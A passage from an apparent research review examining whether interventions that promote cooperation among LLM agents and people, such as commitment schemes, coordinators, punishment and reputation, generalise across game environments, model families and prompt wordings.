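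- **Debt rollover.** Eight creditors have lent to one borrower. Two of the loans fall due in each of rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7, and a creditor can then demand repayment or extend the loan.
- **Crowdfunding.** Fifteen investors can each pledge one unit to a project, which needs fourteen units within nine rounds.

Fu and colleagues compare three schemes that let agents commit their money. With compensated commitments, the bank, borrower or founder offers to pay agents who promise to stay. With centralised agreements, the same party asks for that promise without offering payment, and agents can leave after one round's notice. With coalitions, the depositors, creditors or investors organise themselves. Fu and colleagues tested seven language models, running each combination of model, setting and scheme five times. The table shows average welfare on a scale from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best possible),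 with the number of successful runs out of 35 in brackets.

| Scheme | Bank run | Debt rollover | Crowdfunding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.215 (8) | 0.168 (6) | 0.792 (27) |
| Compensated commitments | 0.507 (19) | 0.514 (18) | 0.819 (34) |
| Centralised agreements | 0.615 (25) | 0.627 (22) | 0.876 (30) |
| Coalitions | 0.737 (26) | 0.555 (20) | 0.921 (30) |

All three schemes raised average welfare in all three settings, but coalitions raised it most in bank runs and crowdfunding, and centralised agreements raised it most in debt rollover. In crowdfunding, the ranking also depends on which outcome is measured. Compensated commitments got the most projects launched, but barely sooner than with no scheme, so investors' money sat idle for longer than under coalitions.

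Fu and colleagues explain the change of leader only in general terms, citing differences in timing, the direction of funding and what the central player owes. A more specific reason may lie in their parameters. The bank can lose about 8.5 of its 15 units of deposits before it becomes insolvent, so it needs a broad group of depositors to stay, but no particular depositor. Coalitions committed an average of 6.35 units in the first round, close to the roughly 6.5 that must stay.

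The borrower has much less room because its cash covers only a fifth of one loan and its first assets mature in round 4. If both creditors whose loans fall due in round 1 demand repayment, the borrower has to sell so many assets at a discount that it becomes insolvent immediately. Without a scheme, 26 of the 29 failures came before any assets had matured. Under a centralised agreement, the borrower can approach those early creditors specifically, while a coalition depends on who chooses to join. Fu and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits their observation that schemes succeed by securing commitments early.

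Compensated commitments never produced the highest welfare, partly because each promised payment adds to what the bank or borrower owes. Central players made few of these offers. In bank runs, they secured an average of 8.9 units this way, compared with 11.9 under coalitions.

The evidence that the best intervention differs between environments is weaker than the evidence that the interventions help overall. Coalitions beat centralised agreements by 0.12 in bank runs and lost to them by 0.07 in debt rollover. The standard errors of these differences, calculated from the seven models' averages, are about 0.12 and 0.15. One model, DeepSeek, went against the trend in debt rollover, where it failed in all five runs with centralised agreements and succeeded in four of five with coalitions.

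### Changing the numbers and changing the game

Fu and colleagues also reran each setting with more and less favourable financial parameters, such as asset returns, starting cash and funding goals. Under all three sets of parameters, coalitions ranked first in bank runs and centralised agreements ranked first in debt rollover. In crowdfunding, the top-ranked intervention changed when the parameters were favourable. Fu and colleagues conclude that their results are more robust to different economic conditions than to different financial problems. However, the reruns used only four of the seven models and left out DeepSeek, so the ranking in debt rollover may be less stable than it looks.

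*CoopEval* shows a similar pattern. In the prisoner's dilemma, Tewolde and colleagues varied the number of past rounds agents could see from two to four, and the probability of another round from 0.7 to 0.9. Repetition scored between 77% and 86% at every setting, and the reputation systems between 32% and 54%. But repetition scored 33% in the public goods game, so testing it only in variations of the prisoner's dilemma would have made it seem more dependable than it was.

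In the same tests, the score under the simpler reputation system rose from 32% to 54% as the chance of another round fell from 0.9 to 0.7. In theory, a lower chance should make cooperation harder, because agents have less to lose by defecting. Longer histories also tended to lower cooperation under reputation. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that language models may handle long histories poorly, but they have no explanation for the rise in the score.

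### One agent for everyone or one for each user

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that the direction of an effect can carry over from one environment to another. It studies AI agents that carry out tasks for different people who share a limited resource. In one arrangement, each person has a separate agent, and the agents can message one another. In the other, a single coordinator serves everybody. The paper compares the two in 77 scenarios across four environments, usually with 20 runs per scenario. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 as a percentage of the best achievable outcome.

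| Environment | Scenarios | Coordinator (Opus / Sonnet) | Separate agents (Opus / Sonnet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | 25 | 64 / 32 | 30 / 12 |
| Programmers merging code before a deadline | 3 | 92 / 93 | 81 / 78 |
| Patients seeking urgent appointments at a full clinic | 24 | 84 / 74 | 71 / 65 |
| People placing a group order or booking | 25 | about twice the rate of separate agents | – |

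The coordinator did better in all four environments, with an advantage ranging from about 9 points for Sonnet in the clinic to 34 for Opus with the computing budget. In the clinic, where Paliskara and colleagues tested five models, the advantage also depended on whether facts about a patient came in over several calls or in one. With GPT-5.6-sol, it was 36 points with several calls but only 4 with one.

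The coordinator's advantage may have held across environments because a coordinator removes much of the dilemma. One agent knows everyone's requests and has no rivals, so the comparison doesn't show that agents with separate goals have learned to cooperate. Separate agents can still do better than a coordinator. When Paliskara and colleagues told the clinic's separate agents to insist on same-day bookings, act on information from other callers and book before ending the call, Opus's score rose to 95%, compared with the coordinator's 84%.

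Interventions that kept the agents separate had less consistent effects across environments. In the computing budget environment, allowing agents to send messages raised the score from 7% to 30% for Opus and from 2% to 12% for Sonnet. In the clinic, Opus scored 81% without messages and 70% with them, in the runs that can be compared directly. Agents there could already share information through patient notes and the calendar, so they had less need for messages.

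Putting one agent in charge also helped in some environments but not others. Teams sharing the computing budget did better with a lead at every team size. In group bookings, letting only a lead complete the order made almost no difference. With this rule, Opus honoured the request in 47% of previously failed runs, compared with 46% when those runs were simply repeated. The problem was that agents often completed an order before reading a relevant message. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages raised the figure to 73%. The two kinds of lead had different powers, so this compares related interventions, not identical ones.

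*When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow* (Fei, Guo and Xiao, 2026) gives a larger ranking of ways to organise agents. Its framework, SocialSystemArena, turns seven historical governments into rules for who plans, reviews and carries out a task. The paper tests these structures and a single agent with three language models, on one set of 23 fairly short tasks and another of 104 longer ones. The agents had no conflicting interests and were scored on how well they completed the tasks, so the results are about organisation more than cooperation.

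Five different structures came first across the six combinations of model and task set. The ranking differed between the short and longer tasks even when results were averaged over the three models. A structure based on Edo Japan, in which several agents work in parallel, led on the short tasks with 61% but came sixth of seven on the longer tasks with 36%, slightly below the single agent. The structures also differed less on the longer tasks. For a given model, the best and worst results, including the single agent's, were 8 to 12 points apart on those tasks, compared with 57 to 61 on the short ones.

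Only one structure, a simple chain of specialists based on the Qin and Han dynasties, beat the single agent in all six combinations, by 1.5 to 48 points. Fei and colleagues evaluated each combination only once, so the smallest of these gains could be due to chance.

### Direction, size and ranking

The direction of an effect was the most consistent result across environments. In *CoopEval*, counting the stag hunt, the average payoff was higher with a mechanism than without one in 23 of 25 combinations of mechanism and game. The two exceptions were the reputation systems in the traveler's dilemma. In FRAIL, all nine combinations of scheme and setting improved average welfare. The coordinator in *Worse Together* was better in all four environments. But the direction did not always hold, as with envy in Cleanup and messages in the clinic.

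These counts probably overstate how dependable the interventions are, because in most of the environments an intervention could do little harm. Agents in *CoopEval*'s four dilemmas obtained only 7% of the possible gain without a mechanism, so their results could hardly get worse. Fu and colleagues set their parameters so that agents could succeed together but might well fail without help. All three of their schemes also gave agents more recent information, which may be part of the reason all three helped.

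Interventions could do more harm in Ng and Shen's market, because honest agents already did fairly well there. In the market's single run, those agents did slightly worse with contracts, although the prediction interval from *CoopEval*'s games implied a large gain. Contracts also worked differently there, because agents negotiated a new one for each trade instead of voting on one for a single decision.

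Effect sizes were much less stable. Repetition added two and a half times as many points in the trust game as in the public goods game, and the coordinator's advantage varied nearly fourfold between environments and models. Contracts had the most consistent effect of the interventions in *CoopEval*, but they were tested in four small games with the same six models.

Rankings of interventions carried over least well from one environment to another, even when they were stable across parameter values within one environment. Parts of a ranking sometimes held. In all four of *CoopEval*'s main dilemmas, repetition beat the simpler reputation system, which beat the fuller one. But in the stag hunt, both reputation systems beat repetition, and contracts, the best mechanism overall, came last among the mechanisms.

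## Which features of a setting decide whether an intervention helps?

Whether an intervention helps depends on features of its environment, such as how long partners stay together or how much a contribution is worth to the group. If those features change, the same intervention can stop working or do harm. Two short calculations show this, one for repeated play and one for punishment. Large experiments on people then show which features matter in practice for punishment.

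### How long partners must expect to meet

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the threat to defect forever after the first defection works if a defector loses more in later rounds than it gains at once. As before, δ is the probability that another round follows, R is the payoff when both cooperate, P when both defect, and T for defecting against a cooperator. If both players always cooperate, each expects

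R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ)

A player who defects now gets T once and P in every later round, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives the cooperation threshold:

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

The numerator is the immediate gain from defecting. The denominator is that gain plus R − P, the loss in each later round. The threshold therefore rises when the gain grows or the later loss shrinks. With the earlier payoffs of T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, the threshold is 0.5, so a δ of 0.8 is enough.

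Now suppose P rises to 1.8, perhaps because traders who stop cooperating can do almost as well on their own. The threshold becomes 1/1.2 = 0.83. At δ = 0.8, permanent cooperation is still worth 10 points, but defection is worth 10.2.

The threat can also fail with the original payoffs. Suppose that after each round the partners stay together with probability 0.5, and otherwise each gets a new partner who knows nothing about the past. A defector then faces punishment in the next round only if the game continues and the partnership survives, which happens with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The expected loss over all later rounds is 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + …, or about 0.67 points, which is less than the 1 point the defector gains immediately.

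| Environment | Effective δ | Threshold | Does the threat work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original payoffs, stable partners | 0.8 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Mutual defection pays 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.83 | No |
| Half of partnerships end each round, nobody else learns of a defection | 0.4 | 0.50 | No |
| Half of partnerships end each round, every new partner learns of it and punishes it | 0.8 | 0.50 | Yes |

All four environments are prisoner's dilemmas, but the last two rows show that the value of a reputation system depends on whether partners change. It can make cooperation stable when partners keep changing, but it isn't needed when they stay together, because the threat of retaliation already works.

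In this calculation, small changes to δ have either no effect or a very large one. Raising δ from 0.2 to 0.4 leaves the threat useless, raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 makes cooperation stable, and raising it from 0.6 to 0.8 has no further effect. Three teams could each test an increase of 0.2 and disagree about whether longer relationships promote cooperation.

However, the threshold does not predict how often agents will cooperate. The same formula gives 0.5 for *CoopEval*'s prisoner's dilemma and public goods game, and 0.25 for its traveler's dilemma. Since δ was the same in all three games, the threshold cannot explain why repetition worked so much better in the prisoner's dilemma than in the other two.

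*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested more directly whether language models respond to δ. Groups of four agents received 20 coins each per round and could put any number into a common pot, which returned 0.4 coins to every member for each coin contributed. Some agents were told that the game would last ten rounds, and others that each round would be followed by another with probability 0.8. Full contribution can be stable in the open-ended version because 0.8 is above this game's threshold of 0.5. In the ten-round version, purely selfish players have no reason to contribute in the last round, and by the same logic none in any earlier round. In theory, contributions in the two versions could therefore differ by as much as 20 coins per player per round.

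The largest model, Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters, contributed 1.8 to 3.3 coins more in the open-ended game. Smaller models showed no such difference. When told that a round was the last, the largest model usually contributed as much as before. Teo concludes that these models recall a response that fits the general type of game rather than working through the consequences. The models were small and fairly old, and Teo notes that stronger ones have defected in the last round of other games. At least for weaker agents, a change in δ that should be decisive in theory may have little effect.

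### When punishment costs more than it gains

Whether punishment leaves a group richer or poorer depends partly on how much cooperation is worth. In a public goods game, the group receives M coins for every coin a player contributes, so each one increases the group's total by M − 1.

Suppose a player spends two coins on punishment with an impact of three, so the target loses three coins for each coin spent. The group loses 2 + 6 = 8 coins. If the target responds by contributing five more coins, the net result for the group is

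5(M − 1) − 8

The group gains 2 coins at M = 3, breaks even at M = 2.6, and loses 7 coins at M = 1.2. Contributions rise by 5 coins at both M = 3 and M = 1.2, so a researcher who measured only contributions would report equal success in both cases.

More generally, let x be the number of extra coins contributed, s the number of coins spent on punishing, and k the impact. Punishment leaves the group better off if

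x(M − 1) > s(1 + k)

Several features of an environment affect this balance besides M:

- **Room for improvement.** A player who already contributes 18 of 20 coins can add only two more, so x is small.
- **Length.** If one punishment leads to five extra coins in every later round, the group at M = 1.2 recovers its 8 coins after eight rounds. In a game that ends sooner, it never does.
- **Need for enforcement.** A threat that nobody has to carry out raises x while s stays at zero.
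- **Choice of target.** If players punish those who contribute a lot, s rises and x may even be negative.

The effect of k is harder to predict. Taking 6 coins from a defector costs the group 12 coins in total when k is 1 and 7.5 when k is 4, so a higher k makes a given fine less wasteful. But if players keep spending the same amount on punishment as k rises, they will destroy more coins.

### One game in 360 versions

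Experimenters have studied punishment for more than two decades, usually changing one or two features at a time. Because their experiments also differed in many other ways, the results were hard to compare. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) varied 14 features at once under a common procedure in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*. MIT Sloan (2026), announcing the study's publication in *Science*, described it as the first empirical demonstration of this approach, called integrative experiment design.

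| Feature | Values |
|---|---|
| Punishment | available or not |
| Group size | 2 to 20 players |
| Length | 1 to 30 rounds |
| Return to each player per coin contributed | 0.06 to 0.7 coins |
| Size of contribution | any amount, or all or nothing |
| Default | coins start in the private account (opt-in) or in the common fund (opt-out) |
| Communication | group chat or none |
| Others' earnings | visible or hidden |
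| Identity of those who punish or reward | revealed or hidden |
| Number of rounds | known or unknown |
| Cost of one unit of punishment or reward | 1 to 4 coins |
| Impact of punishment | target loses 1 to 4 coins per coin spent |
| Reward | available or not |
| Impact of reward | recipient gains 0.5 to 1.5 coins per coin spent |

M is the return to each player multiplied by the group size, so it varied widely. In a group of two, M was at most 1.4, and an extra coin was worth at most 0.4 coins to the group. M could reach 14 in a group of twenty, which made an extra coin worth up to 13.

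In every round, players received 20 coins, decided how much to contribute, saw what the others had contributed, and could then punish or reward them if the rules allowed. The researchers tested each setting with and without punishment. In the first wave they sampled 320 conditions and ran each one once, which suits the search for patterns across many settings. In the second they drew 20 new settings at random, giving 40 conditions, and kept 8 to 12 valid games in each to measure the effect in each setting more precisely. The two waves included 7,100 people, who made 147,618 decisions.

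To compare welfare across such different games, Alsobay and colleagues rescaled each group's earnings. On their scale of normalised efficiency, a group scores 0 if nobody contributes and 1 if everybody contributes everything and nobody punishes or rewards. The averages were:

| Outcome | First wave, without → with punishment | Second wave, without → with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Share of coins contributed | 73% → 80% | 74% → 82% |
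| Normalised efficiency | 0.71 → 0.63 | 0.72 → 0.68 |

Punishment raised contributions but lowered average efficiency in both waves, although the drop in the second wave was only borderline significant (p = 0.056). Without punishments or rewards, efficiency on this scale equals the share of coins contributed, so the extra contributions in the first wave should have raised efficiency by about 7 points. Instead, it fell by about 9. If rewards had a similar effect with and without punishment, punishment must have directly reduced groups' earnings by roughly 15 points of the possible gain in the first wave and about 12 in the second.

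Effects differed widely between settings, which can't be seen from the averages. In the first wave, the measured effect on efficiency ranged from a 44% fall (from 0.78 to 0.44) to a 43% rise (from 0.56 to 0.80). In the second, it ranged from a 44% fall (from 0.72 to 0.40) to a 29% rise (from 0.63 to 0.81).

### Communication mattered most

To find out which features accounted for these differences, Alsobay and colleagues trained statistical models on 150 matched pairs of games from the first wave and tested them on the 20 settings of the second. Each model predicted a setting's efficiency with punishment from its features and its efficiency without punishment. The most accurate model was an elastic net, a kind of regression that shrinks weak effects towards zero. It included interactions between pairs of features.

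A feature's importance is how much the elastic net's error grew when that feature's values were shuffled among the 20 new settings. Shuffling communication increased the error by 60%. The next most important features were the default (18%), the length of the game (11.5%) and the availability of rewards (4.6%). Whether players could contribute any amount and whether they could see each other's earnings also ranked high.

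Group chat consistently made punishment more beneficial. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that players who can talk agree on what they expect of one another, which could prevent arbitrary punishment and retaliation. Rewards and a higher return on contributions also consistently made punishment more beneficial. The arithmetic of punishment would imply the effect of a higher return, but knowing the return hardly improved the predictions. This may be because a coin's value to the group depends on the return multiplied by the group size, so neither feature measures it alone.

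Whether other features helped or harmed depended on the rest of the setting. Longer games made punishment more beneficial only if players could communicate, and the benefit was smaller if they could see each other's earnings. An experimenter who compared short and long games only without chat would therefore conclude that length does not matter. Groups that can talk may settle on a norm early and rarely need to enforce it, so later rounds add contributions with little spending on punishment. The experiment did not test this explanation. If it is correct, the advice that groups need many rounds to recover what punishment costs them may not apply to groups that cannot communicate, because more rounds may only bring them more punishment.

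The default's effect was even less predictable. Starting the coins in the common fund made punishment help more when players could withdraw any amount, but less when they had to withdraw all or nothing. When earnings were visible, the benefit was smaller and the harm was greater.

The features that define punishment mattered least. Its impact relative to its cost had almost no influence on the accuracy of the predictions. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that the surrounding conditions may matter more than the design of the punishment, or that the model may have picked up accidental patterns in the first wave. The opposing effects of k described above could also explain this. A stronger punishment wastes less for a given fine, but it does more damage if people use it just as often.

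Features of a setting can combine in ways that no experimenter planned. In one game, fifteen players used the chat to organise a ring in which everyone spent all their coins on rewarding the others in every round. This required both chat and rewards. Their efficiency reached 27 on a scale where full cooperation scores 1. The researchers excluded the game as an outlier, which is reasonable when estimating a typical effect.

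### How well the features predict the effect

The elastic net's predictions for the 20 new settings had a typical error of 4.5 percentage points of efficiency, measured as earnings relative to full cooperation. Applying the average effect from the first wave to every new setting, regardless of its features, would have given an error of 6.8 points, and assuming no effect would have given 7.1. Using the features therefore cut the error by about a third.

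The researchers gave the same task to 500 members of the public and 53 academics, including six who had published on public goods games. They averaged the forecasts within each group. The academics' average had an error of 6.5 points and the public's 6.4, hardly better than the 6.6 from guessing the same value every time. None of the 553 individual forecasters beat the elastic net. The academics presumably knew from the literature that communication, game length and group size can matter, but this did not help them predict the combined effect in a particular setting.

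The comparison is a little less decisive than it appears from these figures. The best member of the public almost matched the model's score, and the 95% confidence interval for the model's advantage over the academics, −0.10 to 3.71 points, just included zero. In cross-validation on the first wave, a random forest and a neural network also had slightly smaller errors than the winning model, an elastic net. A team that had to commit to one model in advance might well have picked either of them, and their errors in the new settings were 5.4 and 5.8 points. The elastic net's R², the share of the variation between new settings that a model explains, was 0.53, compared with about 0.33 for the random forest and about 0.23 for the neural network.

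The interactions are more tentative than the model's overall accuracy, because the elastic net chose among roughly a hundred possible terms using 150 pairs of games. Alsobay and colleagues preregistered the settings of the second wave and the contest with human forecasters, but describe their other analyses as exploratory. The evidence for communication is strong, but the claim that opt-out defaults do harm when contributions are all or nothing needs a dedicated test.

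### How much the effect really varies

The extreme values of −44% and +43% also exaggerate how much the true effect varies. In the first wave, each condition ran only once, so the researchers sorted similar conditions into 20 clusters, with partly arbitrary boundaries, and estimated the effect in each. The cluster with the largest fall in efficiency had an estimated effect of −34 points with a standard error of 22, which is compatible with no effect. The cluster with the largest rise had an estimated effect of +25 points with a standard error of 7, which is good evidence that punishment helps in some settings, even though it does harm on average.

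The second wave provides a better measure because each setting had several games. Even there, the largest and smallest of 20 estimates are extreme partly by chance. I², the share of the variation between estimates that reflects true differences, was 34% in the first wave and 37% in the second. A standard test for differences between settings gave p = 0.066 in the first wave, 0.048 in the second and 0.019 for both combined. Randomisation tests gave stronger evidence, with p below 0.01 in each wave.

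Judging from the scatter between games, the estimated effect in one setting of the second wave has a standard error of about 10 points. If 37% of the variation between settings is real, the true effect has a standard deviation (τ) of roughly 7 points around an average of −4. If true effects are normally distributed, punishment would increase efficiency in a little over a quarter of settings, and effects as large as the extreme estimates would be rare. The distribution may, however, have a longer tail on the harmful side. Where M is close to 1, the group has little to gain from cooperation, so even modest spending on punishment outweighs the possible benefit.

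The study varied the rules of the game but kept the type of player the same. Nearly all participants were English speakers in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, recruited through the online platform Prolific. The rest came from a panel on Amazon Mechanical Turk. An older experiment instead compared different kinds of players under the same rules.

### The same game in sixteen cities

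In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thoni and Gachter (2008) had 1,120 university students in 16 cities play the same public goods game. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds. Each player received 20 coins per round, and each coin contributed returned 0.4 coins to every member. In one version, players could pay 1 coin to take 3 from another member, up to ten times per member in each round. Players never learned who had punished them. The table shows the average contribution out of 20.

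| City | Without punishment | With punishment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 | +9.2 |
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 | +8.7 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 | +8.1 |
| Zurich | 9.3 | 16.2 | +6.9 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 | +6.8 |
| St. Gallen | 10.1 | 16.7 | +6.6 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 | +6.2 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 | +5.9 |
| Bonn | 9.2 | 14.5 | +5.3 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 | +2.4 |
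| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 | +2.0 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 | +1.7 |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 10.6 | 10.9 | +0.3 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 | −0.1 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 | −0.7 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 | −0.7 |

The rules were the same in every city, but punishment almost tripled contributions in Melbourne and had no effect in Athens. The increase was at least weakly significant in 11 of the 16 cities.

The cities differed mainly in whom people punished. Players in every city punished those who contributed less than they did, and the severity differed only slightly between cities. But in some cities players also punished people who had contributed as much as they had or more, which Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment. This was rare in Boston, but people in Muscat and Athens punished generous players about as harshly as free riders. Players have little reason to contribute more if doing so doesn't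 protect them from punishment. The more antisocial punishment a city had, the less it gained from punishment (a rank correlation of −0.76) and the less its low contributors responded to being punished (−0.87).

Herrmann and colleagues think revenge is a likely motive, because players who had been punished in one round tended to punish antisocially in the next. Antisocial punishment was also more common in countries with a weaker rule of law and more tolerance of tax evasion and fare dodging. The study compared only 16 groups of students, which differed in many other ways, so these correlations do not show what caused the behaviour.

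Such punishment is especially expensive in this game. With four players and a return of 0.4, M is 1.6, so each extra coin in the fund adds 0.6 to the group's total. Each unit of punishment destroys 4 coins, so a group needs almost seven extra coins in contributions to offset it. The average increase of 8.7 coins in Boston would offset about 1.3 units per player in each round, while the increase of 2 coins in Samara would offset only 0.3.

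A city's contributions without punishment did not show how much they would rise with it. When nobody could punish, students in Boston, Zurich, Bonn and Samara all contributed between 9.2 and 9.7 coins. With punishment, contributions rose by 8.7 coins in Boston, 6.9 in Zurich, 5.3 in Bonn and 2.0 in Samara.

Researchers' conclusions would also have depended on which cities they chose. Earlier experiments with similar designs had always found that punishment raised cooperation, but they were all from the United States and Western Europe. In this study, the effects were weakest in the kinds of cities that earlier researchers had rarely studied.

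### From people to simulated agents

The arithmetic of punishment is the same for any agents. If M is 1.2 and a punishment destroys 8 coins, the group must contribute 40 extra coins to break even, whether its members are students, language models or scripted programs. A researcher can therefore work out from a simulation's rules how far contributions would have to rise for punishment to break even. How far they actually rise, and how much the agents spend on punishing, depend on the agents.

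The available evidence suggests that models' responses can be opposite to people's. Teo also ran the sixteen-city game with punishment on six sizes of Qwen 2.5. In the human benchmark that Teo uses, punishment raises last-round contributions by about 12 coins. In the models, it lowered them at every size, by 0.25 to 2.3 coins.

One reason may be that punishment had no decline to prevent among the models. Without punishment, people's contributions fell by 0.91 coins per round in the St. Gallen data, while the models' contributions stayed level or rose slightly.

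Three of the six models also punished high contributors more than low ones, whereas students in some cities punished the two about equally. However, two of the three did so most strongly in the first round, before anyone had been punished, and no model tended to punish more after being punished itself. So the pattern resembles human antisocial punishment but appeared without the revenge that probably motivates it in people. This evidence is weak because the pattern changed with model size and the wording of the instructions, and because Teo's program counted any answer it could not read as a decision not to punish.

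In *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models playing the participants in the 14-feature experiment can reproduce its results. They simulated 250 games from the experiment's second wave and compared the spread of group efficiency with the human results. On their scale, 0 is the match expected if players contributed at random and 100 is the match expected from a second sample of people. Models given only the rules of the game scored −1.0. Giving them general descriptions of people, such as demographics and survey answers, raised the score to 18.6 at best.

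A single behavioural trait, how sharply a person cuts contributions after others free-ride or behave badly, raised the score to 65.5. Na and colleagues took the trait's values from participants in the first wave. The trait also helped in settings the model had no data on, which suggests that some knowledge about people transfers between versions of one game. Such knowledge did not always transfer between different games. When the researchers took their profiles from a game in which players request sums of money, the score fell to −68.

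Na and colleagues compared simulated and human outcomes separately in each condition and then averaged the mismatches, so even the score of 65.5 does not show that the simulation accurately predicts the effect of punishment on people in a given setting. That effect needs its own test because, in the sixteen cities, groups that behaved alike without punishment responded to it very differently.

For someone testing punishment on simulated agents, the human experiments are most useful as a guide to which features to vary. Communication is the first candidate, and it is worth varying together with the length of the game, because testing each separately could miss their combined effect. The experiments don't justify assuming that chat will help language models as it helped people, or using τ = 7 points as the variation to expect among artificial agents.

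## How much depends on the agents and on the wording of the simulation?

Language models differ from one another as well as from people, so a result can fail to carry over when a different model plays, even if the rules, payoffs and number of agents stay the same. It can also fail to carry over when researchers describe the same game in other words. A language model may react to the game's name, for example, which has no effect on a program that plays tit-for-tat.

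### One persona in three formats

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, changed how a prompt presented information without changing the information. Two copies of a language model played a prisoner's dilemma for ten rounds. If both cooperated, each earned 3 points, and if both defected, each earned 1. If only one defected, the defector earned 5 and the other earned nothing. The experiment covered four model families, with 30 runs per condition.

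Ye and colleagues gave each agent a persona, a short description of the character it should play. The persona was a strategic player who maximises long-term payoff, looks for patterns to exploit, adjusts its strategy to gain an advantage and stays competitive. They wrote it as two sentences of prose, as four bullet points and as a small table. GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of rounds with the prose version and in 23.0% with the bulleted version, a drop of 75.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 62 to 88).

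| Model | List instead of prose | Table instead of prose |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 points | −1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 | −14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 | −36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.3 | −7.7 |

The prose and the list arguably differ a little in meaning, since the list puts staying competitive on its own line. But the table contains the same four phrases as the list, each with a label such as "Goal" or "Style", and GPT-5.2 cooperated about as often with the table as with the prose. The 74-point gap between the list and the table must therefore come from the layout and the labels.

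Other changes in wording mattered less. Ye and colleagues described the game in standard terms, in moral terms (cooperating fairly or exploiting the other person) and in terms of risk. The largest difference in cooperation between two descriptions was 19 points for GPT-5.2 and 3 to 9 points for the other models. Changing how the prompt recorded past rounds altered GPT-5.2's cooperation by at most 6 points. The largest change for any model was 14 points, for Gemini, but it was not statistically significant.

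GPT-5.2 cooperated 19 points more under the moral description than under the standard one, so it cooperated in at most 81% of rounds under the standard one. This is another inconsistency, because its agents had the prose persona, which produced 98.2% cooperation in the persona experiment. The prompt or the model presumably differed in some other way between the two experiments.

None of these experiments tested an intervention, but they show how wording could affect whether one appears to work. A mediator could raise GPT-5.2's cooperation by at most 1.8 points with the prose persona, but by up to 77 points with the list. Two teams that worded the persona differently could therefore add the same mediator to the same game and disagree about whether it was useful.

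An earlier position paper by the same team, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), draws on the same experiments, so it is not independent confirmation.

### How interaction changes the difference

It would be cheaper to check a prompt by letting one agent play against scripted opponents. To find out whether that is enough, Ye and colleagues also had each model play against tit-for-tat, a player that always cooperates, one that always defects and one that chooses at random. They then calculated

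A = S_LLM − S_fixed

S_fixed is the size of the change in cooperation that a new format causes, averaged over the four scripted opponents. S_LLM is the size of the change when two copies of the model play each other. Interaction amplifies the change if A is positive and reduces it if A is negative. The table gives the values, in percentage points, for replacing the prose with the list.

| Model | S_fixed | S_LLM | A |
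|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27.1 | 75.2 | +48.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.5 | 77.7 | +46.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.0 | 35.7 | +28.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.1 | 1.3 | −8.8 |

In three model families, the difference was larger when two copies of the model played each other than when the model played scripted opponents. In one family, it was smaller. The design should produce some increase, because both copies have the new persona and one copy's defection can provoke the other's, whereas three of the four scripted opponents ignore what the model does.

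Replacing the prose with the table produced a different pattern. It moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 59 points against scripted opponents but by only 1 point against its own copy. For Claude, the change was 43 points against scripted opponents and 14 against its own copy. Two copies that start by cooperating may continue because neither defects first, which would hide a difference that appears against less cooperative opponents. A market of identical agents could therefore seem insensitive to wording until a defector joined it.

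### A fishery that most models destroyed

GovSim, a simulation of a shared renewable resource, gives more direct evidence about an intervention. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five agents, all running on the same language model, share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month every agent privately decides how much to catch. The agents then see each other's catches and discuss them, and the remaining stock doubles, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses permanently. A run lasts at most 12 months.

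The five agents can take a total of 50 tons a month from a full lake, because the remaining 50 grow back to 100. Each agent then gets 10 tons a month, or 120 over the year. If each takes 20 tons in the first month, the lake is empty and nobody gets anything after that.

Overfishing is a poor choice even for a selfish agent, except near the end of the simulation. If one agent takes 20 tons from a full lake while the others take 10 each, the 40 tons left grow to 80, so the sustainable catch falls from 50 tons to 40. If the agents share this equally from then on, each gets 8 tons a month instead of 10, and after five months the overfisher has lost the extra 10 tons it gained. Sustaining the fish stock therefore takes foresight more than generosity. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most failures in GovSim to poor reasoning about long-term consequences.

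GovSim has two other scenarios that change the story but not the arithmetic. In one, shepherds decide how many sheep to graze on a shared pasture, and in the other, factory owners decide how much to produce when production pollutes a river. Across all three scenarios, most models exhausted the resource, and even the best sustained it for the full 12 months in fewer than 54% of runs. GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o sustained the fishery, so they must have failed often in at least one of the other two scenarios.

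The intervention was an instruction based on universalisation, the moral test of asking "What if everybody did this?" When agents chose their catch, they were told that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. Piatti and colleagues report that agents managed the resource significantly better with this instruction, but they tested it only in the fishery.

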